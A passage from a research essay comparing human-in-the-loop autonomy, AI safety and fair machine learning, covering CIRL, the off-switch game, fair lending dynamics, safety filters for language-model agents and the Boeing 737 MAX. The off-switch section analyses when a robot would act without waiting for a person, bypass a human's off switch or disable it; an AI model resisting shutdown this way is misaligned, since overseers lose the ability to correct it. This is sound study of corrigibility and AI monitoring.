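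On *failure*, Dean and colleagues distinguish robust systems, which rarely fail, from resilient ones, which fail safely. HIL researchers want both. They want systems to be stable, meaning that they return to the desired state after a disturbance, and to have backup parts in case something breaks. If each of two independent braking systems fails on one trip in 1,000, both fail on one trip in a million. AI safety researchers concentrate on robustness. They hope to prove that a machine will benefit people even in situations nobody planned for, and their main fallback is to switch it off. Fair machine learning researchers expect some failures because people disagree about what fairness requires, so they want people to be able to contest decisions.

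### One drone, three research programmes

Dean and colleagues apply the axes to consumer drones. HIL researchers see the problem as agile flight near unpredictable people. They would ask a regulator which guarantees the drone needs. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration had recently changed its rules to permit deliveries at night. For them, failure means a crash, whether faulty software or a broken part causes it.

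AI safety researchers would be more interested in drones that receive goals instead of commands. A drone might misinterpret its goal, and a swarm could do so on a large scale. Dean and colleagues mention *Slaughterbots*, a film about drones that attack people without human direction. AI safety researchers would forecast such dangers and try to rule them out before anyone deployed the drones.

Fair machine learning researchers would ask whom the drone's camera identifies, and why. If the camera made more mistakes with some groups than others, they might correct the training data or the algorithm. After an incident, they would want the people affected to help decide what happens next. They might also reject a surveillance drone altogether.

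A drone can therefore meet a safety requirement but fail a fairness requirement. Suppose a police drone never comes within five metres of anyone, but spends nine hours out of ten above the same poor district. The guarantee against collisions still holds, because it doesn't depend on whom the drone watches.

### How each field represents a person

Each field would model a woman walking under a drone differently. Human-in-the-loop autonomy treats her as a disturbance with a top speed, or as an agent who reacts to the drone. AI safety researchers treat her as the source of an unknown reward, usually written θ, and want the drone to learn her preferences, which might include not being filmed. Fair machine learning treats her as a member of a group, with a label such as A or B, and the group has a claim to equal treatment.

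Like AI safety researchers, human-in-the-loop researchers learn people's rewards, as Sadigh did for drivers. But Sadigh's car used the driver's reward to predict what the driver would do and then maximised its own reward, whereas AI safety researchers want the machine to maximise the person's reward.

### Learning a reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this aim into a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the human's preferences θ. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as the human acts.

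Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In this game, the human gains by teaching the robot. In the paper's example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human, and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this as her best choice would conclude only that θ is below one half. It would guess 0.25, the middle of that range, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, she loses 0.02 on her own items. But the robot then infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

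The researchers also simulated a demonstrator steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robot later did significantly better when the demonstrator had chosen a route to teach it than when the demonstrator had simply collected the most reward. The demonstrators were programs, so the test shows that teaching helps but doesn't show that people would teach this way.

Solving the game takes a great deal of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Dragan was a co-author, as was Fisac, who worked on the drone that monitors its confidence in its model of a human. AI safety and HIL autonomy have therefore shared researchers as well as mathematics.

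### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same four researchers, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan worth U to the human but is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the plan or presses the off switch.

Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 4 and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the human can always tell a good plan from a bad one, waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because she stops the bad plan. In general, the advantage of waiting is

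Δ = E[p(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs and p(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U. Here Δ is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. The robot's reward has no term for obedience. Waiting pays because the human's decision carries information about U.

The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes or if the robot is already confident.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 20% of the time |
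|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.52 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.78 |

The robot in the bottom row would bypass a human who errs 20% of the time, since acting at once is worth 3.1 and waiting only 2.78. (The paper uses the noisily rational model, so its humans err less when more is at stake.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes do this. For example, they say a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the same calculation would lead an overconfident robot to ignore a competent adult. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that unsure of what people want would not be useful.

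A robot that models the human as a random disturbance has no incentive to wait. If it assumes the human stops half of all plans regardless of their value, waiting in the 60% case is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is less than acting at once. A controller that represents people only as disturbances can avoid hitting them, but it has no incentive of its own to accept their corrections.

The game covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

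### When a fairness rule backfires

The human in the off-switch game can stop a plan but can't ask for an explanation. Contestability gives people affected by a decision a way to challenge it. A person refused a loan might ask the bank why, discover that its records confuse her with someone else, and get the decision reversed. The bank could then look for the same error in other cases. Dean and colleagues argue that a system that can't accommodate this kind of repeated correction may be an unfit use of machine learning, and researchers have considered refusing facial recognition on such grounds.

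Appeals deal with individual decisions, so they don't show how thousands of decisions change a group over time. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Liu, Dean and colleagues, models that change. In the model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. To find a group's average change in score, they multiply the share of people at each score by their chance of getting a loan and by the loan's expected effect on their score, then add up the results.

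In this invented example, a bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so on average it profits from borrowers who have more than an 80% chance of repaying. Repayment raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and default lowers it by 100, so on average a loan raises the credit score of anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. Group A has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 30% chance. Group B has 900 people, of whom 540 have a 90% chance and 360 have a 30% chance. The bank maximizes its profit under each rule.

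| Rule | Loans in group A | Loans in group B | Average change in group A's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20 | 540 | +7 |
| Same lending rate in both groups | 60 | 540 | −3 |
| Same lending rate among people who would repay | 40 | 422 | +8 |

The bank could equalise the overall lending rates by making fewer loans in group B, but that group is so large and profitable that the bank prefers to lend to 60% of both groups. Group A's borrowers then include 20 people with a 30% chance of repaying, who lose 55 points each on average. If group B had only 200 people, the bank would lend to 40% of each group, and the same rule would raise group A's average by 8 points.

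Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that either fairness rule can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither rule is always better. In their model, a bank that maximises profit never lowers the average, as long as it is stricter than the borrowers' own interests require. They report that outcomes on real credit scores from 2003 matched the theory.

The result does not show that banks should abandon fairness rules. If a bank underestimates how likely group A is to repay, it lends too little, and a rule that increases lending helps in more cases. The basic model also assumes that a refusal has no effect on a person's score. Liu, Dean and colleagues suggest choosing loans directly for their effect on the disadvantaged group, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank could make 40 loans in group A and 540 in group B, which would cut its profit from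 280 units to 270. This approach works only if the bank can predict how a loan will affect the borrower.

These are a control engineer's questions, because the decision is an action and the scores are the state it changes. Sarah Dean also co-wrote both 2021 comparisons. Later research adds more feedback. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a 2025 model in which lending policy also changes who applies for loans, and fixed fairness rules again have unintended long-run effects. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites a series of papers on fairness in systems that change over time.

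### How much of the comparison still holds in 2026?

AI safety has changed the most. Andrus and colleagues noted in 2021 that it had no independent conference, but the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its second conference in 2026. Much of the research now concerns models that people already use. In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac divided the field's main methods into training models on human feedback, stress-testing them with hostile inputs, and monitoring them in use.

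Epistemic alignment still describes part of this work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and a program estimates a reward from their choices, typically with the same Boltzmann formula that Sadigh used for pairs of trajectories. But developers also train models to follow written principles, so they now decide some of the values themselves. Mechanism design fits less well, because developers mostly train and test a model instead of setting incentives for everyone who deals with it. Provable benefit remains a hope, since models sometimes fail and developers have to stress-test and monitor them.

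The field no longer tries to reach agreement through forecasting alone. Some people in the field now also call for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing of the most advanced models. These measures would bring AI safety closer to certification, which the table lists under HIL autonomy.

The entries for fair machine learning have held up better, though classification is too narrow to cover research on long-term effects. In human-in-the-loop autonomy, precise control and reachability still fit, even where neural networks estimate the value function. Certification suits aircraft better than robotaxis, whose developers usually set their own operating domains. Stability describes traffic smoothing well, but a safety filter only has to keep a system away from failure, not return it to a particular state.

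### Treating a conversation as a control problem

Bajcsy and Fisac propose combining AI safety with control theory. Control engineers can analyse feedback loops rigorously but often have crude models of people. AI researchers have much richer models of how people talk and behave, but no mature way to work out where a long interaction may lead.

They describe a conversation as a dynamic game. Its state combines the outside world, the AI system's internal representation of the conversation, and the person's beliefs and intentions, which the system cannot observe. The system might write a sentence or carry out an online operation, and the person might reply or do something outside the conversation, such as make a purchase. Each action changes the state, as steering and braking change the state of a car on the road.

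In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl seems harmless, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. The chatbot can prevent this by specifying a microwave-safe bowl at the start, whereas a warning given once the microwave is running may come too late. This is the same problem as braking for a pedestrian while there is still room to stop.

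The proposal also separates values from needs. Values go into the objective that the system maximises, while needs become constraints that it must never violate. Suppose a short answer scores 10 for convenience but has a 1% chance of starting a fire, which carries a penalty of 500. Its average score is 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5. If a longer answer that excludes metal bowls scores 4, a system that maximises the average score gives the short one. A constraint against fires rules out the short answer however convenient it is.

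Their main theorem extends the safety filter's guarantee to conversations. The filter keeps the system out of every state it represents as a failure, whatever the underlying chatbot does, as long as the conversation starts in a state from which a fallback can keep it safe, the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will work, and the person stays within the behaviour the designers allow for.

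The guarantee covers what the system can recognise as failure, which may differ from actual harm. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a chatbot that makes a racist remark and does not detect its effect on the user. That conversation could still satisfy the theorem. They also warn that someone could use the same long-range planning to manipulate people. They argue that a safety filter may be harder to misuse this way because it considers every plausible response without estimating which is most likely.

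### Safety filters for AI agents

Bajcsy and Fisac later helped build such a filter. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a small language model that reads a text description of a situation. The researchers trained it on simulated outcomes, such as collisions, to estimate how close the system would come to failure and to choose a safer action when necessary.

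In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and with no special training, did so in 40%, and a controller similar to ReGuard that knew the exact positions of everything did so in 85%. GPT-5's successors may narrow the gap with ReGuard. ReGuard's monitor detected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery would fail.

The comparison with a filter that only blocks unsafe actions is more informative. Pandya and colleagues trained a version of LlamaGuard, an existing filter of this kind, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the fewest failures because it could stop the simulation before a collision, which a real car at speed cannot do, but it did not help more vehicles reach the goal. Adding a recovery policy helped little, because the monitor predicted only one action ahead and often detected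 danger too late.

They also tested ReGuard on online shopping, where it had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout with a limited number of changes. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the small model they built it from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without extra training. These results don't establish much because the test covered only eight carts.

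In the third test, which involved no human participants, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. When ReGuard intervened only where its monitor detected danger, the share of successful runs rose from 45% to 64%. With a driver instructed to heed only urgent advice, the share rose from 26% to 42%, and 57% of runs still failed. To persuade this driver, ReGuard put the recommended action in capital letters and stressed the danger. The researchers had supplied the correct action in ReGuard's prompt, so the test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could identify that action itself.

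ReGuard also leaves out the virtual adversary in the 2024 proposal. Its value function averages over what may happen next instead of using the worst plausible human response. ReGuard supports the idea that a filter should look several steps ahead and be able to recover, but it offers no guarantee against an unusual user. It also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which is much easier to build for a car than for a conversation about someone's health.

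Other researchers have developed different parts of the idea. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies reachability to a language model's internal states to steer it away from unsafe text. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) puts a filter around a small wheeled robot that GPT-4o controls. The filter has a formal guarantee but needs more computing than the alternative the researchers compared it with. The language model could issue at most 1.5 commands per second.

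*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) returns to worst-case analysis for agents that use software tools. It treats the language model as the controller and the surrounding software as the system under control. A filter built from logs limits the probability of irreversible harm during a task of bounded length. The limit holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for any language model that acts through the filter. The worst case covers uncertainty about the software that the logs don't resolve, so the guarantee is narrower than protection against anything a person might do.

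ReGuard enforces one fixed definition of failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tries to let people state constraints in words instead. A single filter performed about as well as filters trained for each constraint, and it partly generalised to new examples. It was not guaranteed to satisfy an instruction, and it could not handle entirely new types of constraint.

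Fair machine learning has played little part in this merger. Bajcsy and Fisac want many kinds of people to be able to specify their needs. But Pandya and colleagues report only overall success rates, which would not reveal a filter that failed twice as often for users who write in a second language. A user who thinks the filter has misjudged her needs would also want a way to contest its decision, and the 2024 theorem does not require one.

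## Does the field avoid the framing trap?

Andrus and colleagues write that AI safety, fair machine learning and human-in-the-loop (HIL) autonomy "can be viewed as attempts to avoid the framing trap", but that "sometimes the frame is not opened wide enough". Calling them attempts leaves open whether HIL autonomy avoids the trap.

### The argument in steps

Andrus and colleagues do not number their argument, but it runs roughly as follows.

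1. The framing trap is a failure to model the full system. This is Selbst and colleagues' definition.
2. Researchers risk falling into it whenever they draw a boundary around what they study. This follows from the definition, because something outside the boundary may matter.
3. In AI, machine learning and robotics, researchers often choose the inputs, then optimise, and only then fit the result into a larger system. This is a factual claim about working habits, but Andrus and colleagues cite no study of those habits.
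4. The three newer fields add human and social factors to the models of their parent fields. The evidence is strongest here, since anyone can check it against published work, such as planners that contain a driver's reward.
5. Researchers in these fields are beginning to see what is wrong with the older way of working, and are trying to escape the trap. This is an interpretation of their motives.
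6. Some of them still draw the frame too tightly. This is a judgement, which Andrus and colleagues support with an example.

The claim about motives is the weakest part. Sadigh modelled how drivers respond because a car that ignored their responses might never merge. That justifies modelling one driver for a few seconds, but it gives an engineer no reason to keep widening the frame once the car merges well.

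Confusing loans with pretrial detention, the example of a frame that is too small, comes from fair machine learning. Andrus and colleagues say that HIL autonomy's engagement with social questions has been limited so far. Research on people mostly studies one person and one machine, while research on larger systems is mostly technical. They mention exceptions, such as work on fair electricity prices and studies of how robots interact with ideas about race.

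They also think that a field can skilfully avoid the trap and still put off the hardest questions. They note that most technical research on automated vehicles treats effects on traffic and road design as features to model, and does not ask whether such vehicles should dominate future transport. A researcher could add induced demand to a traffic model without asking that question.

### The case that the field succeeds

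HIL researchers have added people to equations that used to leave them out, and this has changed how the machines behave. Cars can merge where a planner that treats other cars as obstacles would wait, and the Nashville controllers took account of the drivers behind them.

The field's guarantees also come with explicit conditions, because a designer has to write down a limit, such as a pedestrian's top speed, before computing anything. By contrast, a vendor who calls a risk score fair may never disclose the assumptions about judges behind that claim.

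Because the operational design domain (ODD) lists such conditions, it could serve as a public agreement. Suppose a company wants to run cars at 36 km/h past a school, on the assumption that pedestrians there walk. Parents can reply that children run. Based on the earlier figures for a pedestrian 13 metres ahead, the city could then limit the cars to 27 km/h, and everyone would know what the company had promised. The parents would need to understand only the assumption about walking, not reachability analysis. At present, though, developers usually write these domains themselves, and nothing in the mathematics requires them to consult parents.

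### The case that it fails

Most of the field's models represent a person by either their movements or their preferences. They leave out employers, regulators and arguments about goals. With robotaxis, for example, an employer decides how many cars each remote assistant must cover, a regulator decides what the company has to disclose, and residents disagree about what their street is for.

Control theory has few suitable places to put staffing, even if an engineer considers it just one more variable. If the engineer models staffing as a disturbance, the design works around it as if it were wind. But a manager chose the staffing level, partly to save money, and could choose differently. A game-theoretic model could include the manager as a player with their own reward, but an engineer who works for that manager may not be free to publish what the company is trading against safety.

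Contested goals are also hard to include, because there may be no agreed standard for a machine to learn. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, call this indeterminacy and distinguish it from uncertainty about norms, which a machine could reduce by learning. A car can learn how much a passenger dislikes sudden braking, but not how a town weighs passengers' time against pedestrians' time if the town has never decided.

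### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard test of Andrus and colleagues' view that aerospace is a good example of a wide frame. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. HIL researchers did not design the aircraft, so the crashes are better evidence about the field they are supposed to learn from than about their own work.

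The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On both flights, the sensor it was using gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

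In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would deal with such a fault. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, traced this assumption in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) to guidance for test pilots, who often had to allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before reacting. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so Boeing expected it to move about 1.1 degrees (0.27 × 4) before the pilot acted, which the pilot should have been able to overcome.

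JATR found no studies to support the guidance. The three-second figure dates from a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. According to Boeing's internal data from 2012, reported by CBS News, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". MCAS could move the stabilizer more than twice as far in ten seconds as in four.

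The simulator tests behind the hazard rating also left out much of what pilots would experience. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the false sensor reading that might trigger it. The test pilots felt heavier controls and saw the nose drop, but the crews on the two flights also had a shaking control column and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to correct the first stabilizer movement about 12 seconds after it started. Boeing had rated the hazard "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the safety requirements were.

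Boeing's assessment treated the four seconds as a fixed fact about pilots, but their reaction times depended partly on Boeing's own choices. Its design determined which alarms would go off together, and the pilots' operating manual left out MCAS.

Information also did not pass from one crew to the next. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the same fault occurred, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. The crew landed safely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic staff, recounts that the captain logged several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

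Regulation also framed the system narrowly. Because the MAX was a modified 737, Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA followed this rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address human factors or the changes' combined effects. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to a newer regulation on equipment that crews use, so nobody designed human factors tests for it. MCAS began as a fairly mild function for high-speed turns, but Boeing made it more aggressive and extended it to low speeds without updating all the certification documents. This resembles the portability trap, though within a single aircraft.

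The calculated risk also depended on what the assessors included. For one MCAS failure rated "hazardous", they had to show a probability of no more than one in ten million. They multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions, so the system itself could have a failure probability as high as one in 10,000 and still meet the requirement. JATR did not regard this as a standard approach.

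A better model of pilots would have solved part of the problem, since anyone could have redone the calculation with ten seconds instead of four. But the FAA also needed the ten-second result, which Boeing did not give it. The committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), describes heavy financial pressure to compete with Airbus. It also says that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf failed to alert the agency to potential safety issues. On balance, the case favours the critics. Aerospace had included the pilot in its frame, but this did little good while Boeing represented the pilot with an untested number and had reasons not to correct it.

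This doesn't make aerospace a bad example overall. Over five years, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to JATR's chair. Regulators also widened the frame after the crashes. *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes an inquiry that started with MCAS and soon covered the whole flight control system and the interface between pilot and aircraft.

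New guidance still has limits. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), published by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), describes a method for predicting pilots' errors. For certification, it limits the method to a qualified crew operating the aircraft from the flight deck. The analysis would therefore exclude events such as a mechanic fitting the faulty sensor to the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* adds that industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots, so a manufacturer could still test a design on people who are unusually good at flying it.

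### System-theoretic safety analysis

The engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, so her approach is natural for control engineers to adopt. In a passage that Dobbe and colleagues quote, she and Joel Moses call safety an emergent property, meaning it arises from how the parts of a system interact. Engineers therefore cannot establish that a system is safe by checking each part alone.

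Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. A team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. It then draws a diagram of the system's controllers, which can include managers and regulators as well as software, showing what each one controls and what feedback it receives. For each command, the team asks whether harm could follow if the command is missing, is given when it should not be, comes at the wrong moment, or lasts too long or too short a time. Finally, it works out how each unsafe command could arise.

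On the MAX, a team would have asked what could make MCAS push the nose down when the nose was not high. One answer is a false sensor reading. The team would then have followed that reading to every other system that used it and found the alarms the pilot would face at the same time. The diagram would also have shown a path for feedback from Boeing's simulator to the FAA, and someone could have asked what information it carried. This is easier to see in hindsight, and Boeing could still have left that question unanswered.

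Leveson and John Thomas report in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found the same accident scenarios and many more, often involving software that had not malfunctioned. That is encouraging, but Leveson and Thomas have a stake in the method, and finding more scenarios does not prove that fewer accidents follow. There is less evidence for machine learning. In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) interviewed people who build, use or audit machine-learning systems in the financial industry. They identified eight areas where these systems become vulnerable and wrote guidelines based on system safety, but had not yet tested whether the guidelines help.

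### Hard choices

Dobbe and colleagues are more concerned with what a system is for. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which two options matter about equally but are so different in kind that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. A designer who scores both options on one scale has made the choice without admitting it.

They identify four stages at which this happens, each with its own dilemma. The questions below apply them to the invented plan for automated cars near a school.

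| Stage | Dilemma | A question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the problem | Involving more people or reaching a decision | Do parents help set the speed, and when does the discussion end? |
| Choosing what to model | Leaving something out or modelling it badly | Should the car guess whether a pedestrian is a child? |
| Optimising | Meeting the specification or working well in practice | Do real children behave like the ones in the simulator? |
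| Putting it into use | Leaving ("exit") or objecting ("voice") | Can families avoid the street or get the speed changed? |

A team that followed the framework would give people ways to dissent at every stage and revisit the specification when they did. It would also keep the option of not building the system. Dobbe and colleagues want the team to resolve only the disagreements that would prevent the system from working, and to leave the rest for the people affected to judge.

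They describe the framework as conceptual and report no trial of it. Three years later, Dobbe and Wolters wrote that it lacked empirical grounding. A company could also choose whom to consult and then present the result as consent. In the case of the MAX, the framework could have helped with some questions but not others. Pilots might well have objected to leaving MCAS out of their manual if they had known about it. But how long pilots take to respond is a factual question, and Boeing needed good measurements more than debate to answer it.

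### Reward Reports

A Reward Report is a document that a team keeps updating while a learning system is in use. Gilbert, Lambert, Dean and Zick, who wrote the 2021 paper with Andrus, proposed it in 2022 with two colleagues. The team records what the system optimises, why they chose that goal, whom the system affects and what would make them change the design. In later entries, they record what has changed and whether the expected effects appeared.

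For traffic smoothing, the first entry might give lower fuel use per kilometre as the goal and state the assumption that the amount of traffic stays constant. The team could also commit to reconsidering the goal if traffic grows by 5%, since engineers might otherwise treat it as settled. Such a commitment suits HIL autonomy well because the people in the model may change their behaviour after the design is finished.

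The 2022 proposal includes sample reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero and a traffic-control project, among others. The samples show that someone can fill in the form for very different systems, but not that doing so changes a company's decisions or prevents harm.

MCAS was not a learning system, but a similar running record might have helped. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low speeds. According to the NTSB, pilots then reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same ratings. A record that listed the change next to every assumption it affected would have made the outdated documents easier to spot. But a company that withholds a test result from its regulator can also leave it out of a report, so the proposal depends on someone having the power to demand the evidence.

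### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by the non-governmental organisation Article 36. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later set two conditions for it. The system has to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, and its behaviour has to be traceable to a person who understands it and can take responsibility.

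A team applying this would list the people who help control a system during its life, from designers to operators. It would then check whether each person has the knowledge, time and authority their role requires. MAX pilots had switches that could stop MCAS, but most did not know MCAS existed, so their control would have failed this check.

This proposal addresses human judgement more directly than the others. A safety filter that steers a driver back towards the child she is avoiding fails the first condition, because it responds to her steering but not to her reason for it. However, the condition does not include a method for a car to detect that reason in half a second.

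Liu and Xu report that the concept has no universally accepted definition and describe it as closer to a philosophy of control than to a specific theory people can act on. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. There seems to be no good evidence that teams who adopt it build safer systems. For now, it is most useful for rejecting designs in which a person is nominally in charge but could not realistically intervene.

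### Clinical training for researchers

Andrus and colleagues would rather change how researchers learn than give them another checklist. They think courses in law, philosophy or the social study of technology can make engineers more cautious, but cannot teach them to anticipate a risk in a place they have never worked. They therefore propose that graduate students train in something like a legal or medical clinic. Supervised by professors, students would consult with clients and serve them over a long period.

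They choose graduate students because these students teach undergraduates, open up new areas of research and often later manage engineering teams. The students would learn to draw a boundary around a technical problem and to explain it to the people affected by the result. For instance, a student who designs delivery drones might spend a year with a tenants' association and find that residents worry more about cameras outside their windows than about collisions.

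The 2021 paper contains no curriculum and leaves the details to future work. There seems to be no published trial of the full proposal in an AI or robotics graduate programme. The closest precedents are in computer security. Students in the Citizen Clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, have helped non-profit organisations defend themselves against digital attacks, and a clinic at Cornell Tech helps people whose partners use technology to spy on them.

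These clinics show that a university can organise this kind of work, but not that former students draw better boundaries around their models. Finding that out would take years and require a comparison with similar students who had no clinical training. The method may also be harder to apply to robots. Someone whose phone is being monitored already has a reason to visit a clinic, but the people a future delivery robot will inconvenience may not know it is coming.

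### When is a frame wide enough?

Every frame leaves something out. If engineers add the pilot to a model, a critic can ask about the airline that trains the pilot, and then about the competition that leads the airline to cut training. A criticism that applies equally to every model doesn't count against any of them. Andrus and colleagues accept that technical work will always rely on framing. They ask researchers to choose frames that are workable and fit the concerns of the people affected, and to explain their choices.

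The objection defeats the literal definition, but not the narrower test of whether anything outside the frame could plausibly reverse the decision the model supports. Suppose engineers think a pilot can recover easily as long as the stabilizer has moved less than 2 degrees (an invented limit). At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS takes 2/0.27 = 7.4 seconds to move it that far. If good studies showed that pilots almost always respond within five seconds, the engineers could use a fixed response time and leave psychology out of the model. Since a test pilot took more than ten seconds, they would have to study what slows pilots down.

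They would also have to ask whether the design changes what they left out. Alarms and manuals affect how quickly pilots react, just as smoother traffic may affect how much people drive. Holding such a quantity constant is reasonable only if the design has little effect on it, or if someone keeps measuring it and can act when it changes.

This test works only for omissions someone has thought of. JATR attributes accidents partly to the limits of people's imagination, and criticises the MCAS design for lacking extra margins for unforeseen conditions. A margin can partly make up for a frame that is too small. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time they show it too high. With those changes, an aircraft can tolerate a slow pilot response even without a better model of pilots.

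The purpose also determines who has to take part. Engineers certifying that a car can stop near a school need to know how fast children run, how well the brakes work and how closely other cars follow. But the town needs to hear from residents to decide whether automated cars should use that street at all, and a more detailed model of residents' movements can't replace hearing from them. A company that offers its safety certificate as proof that the cars belong there has fallen into the framing trap, even if every calculation behind the certificate is correct.
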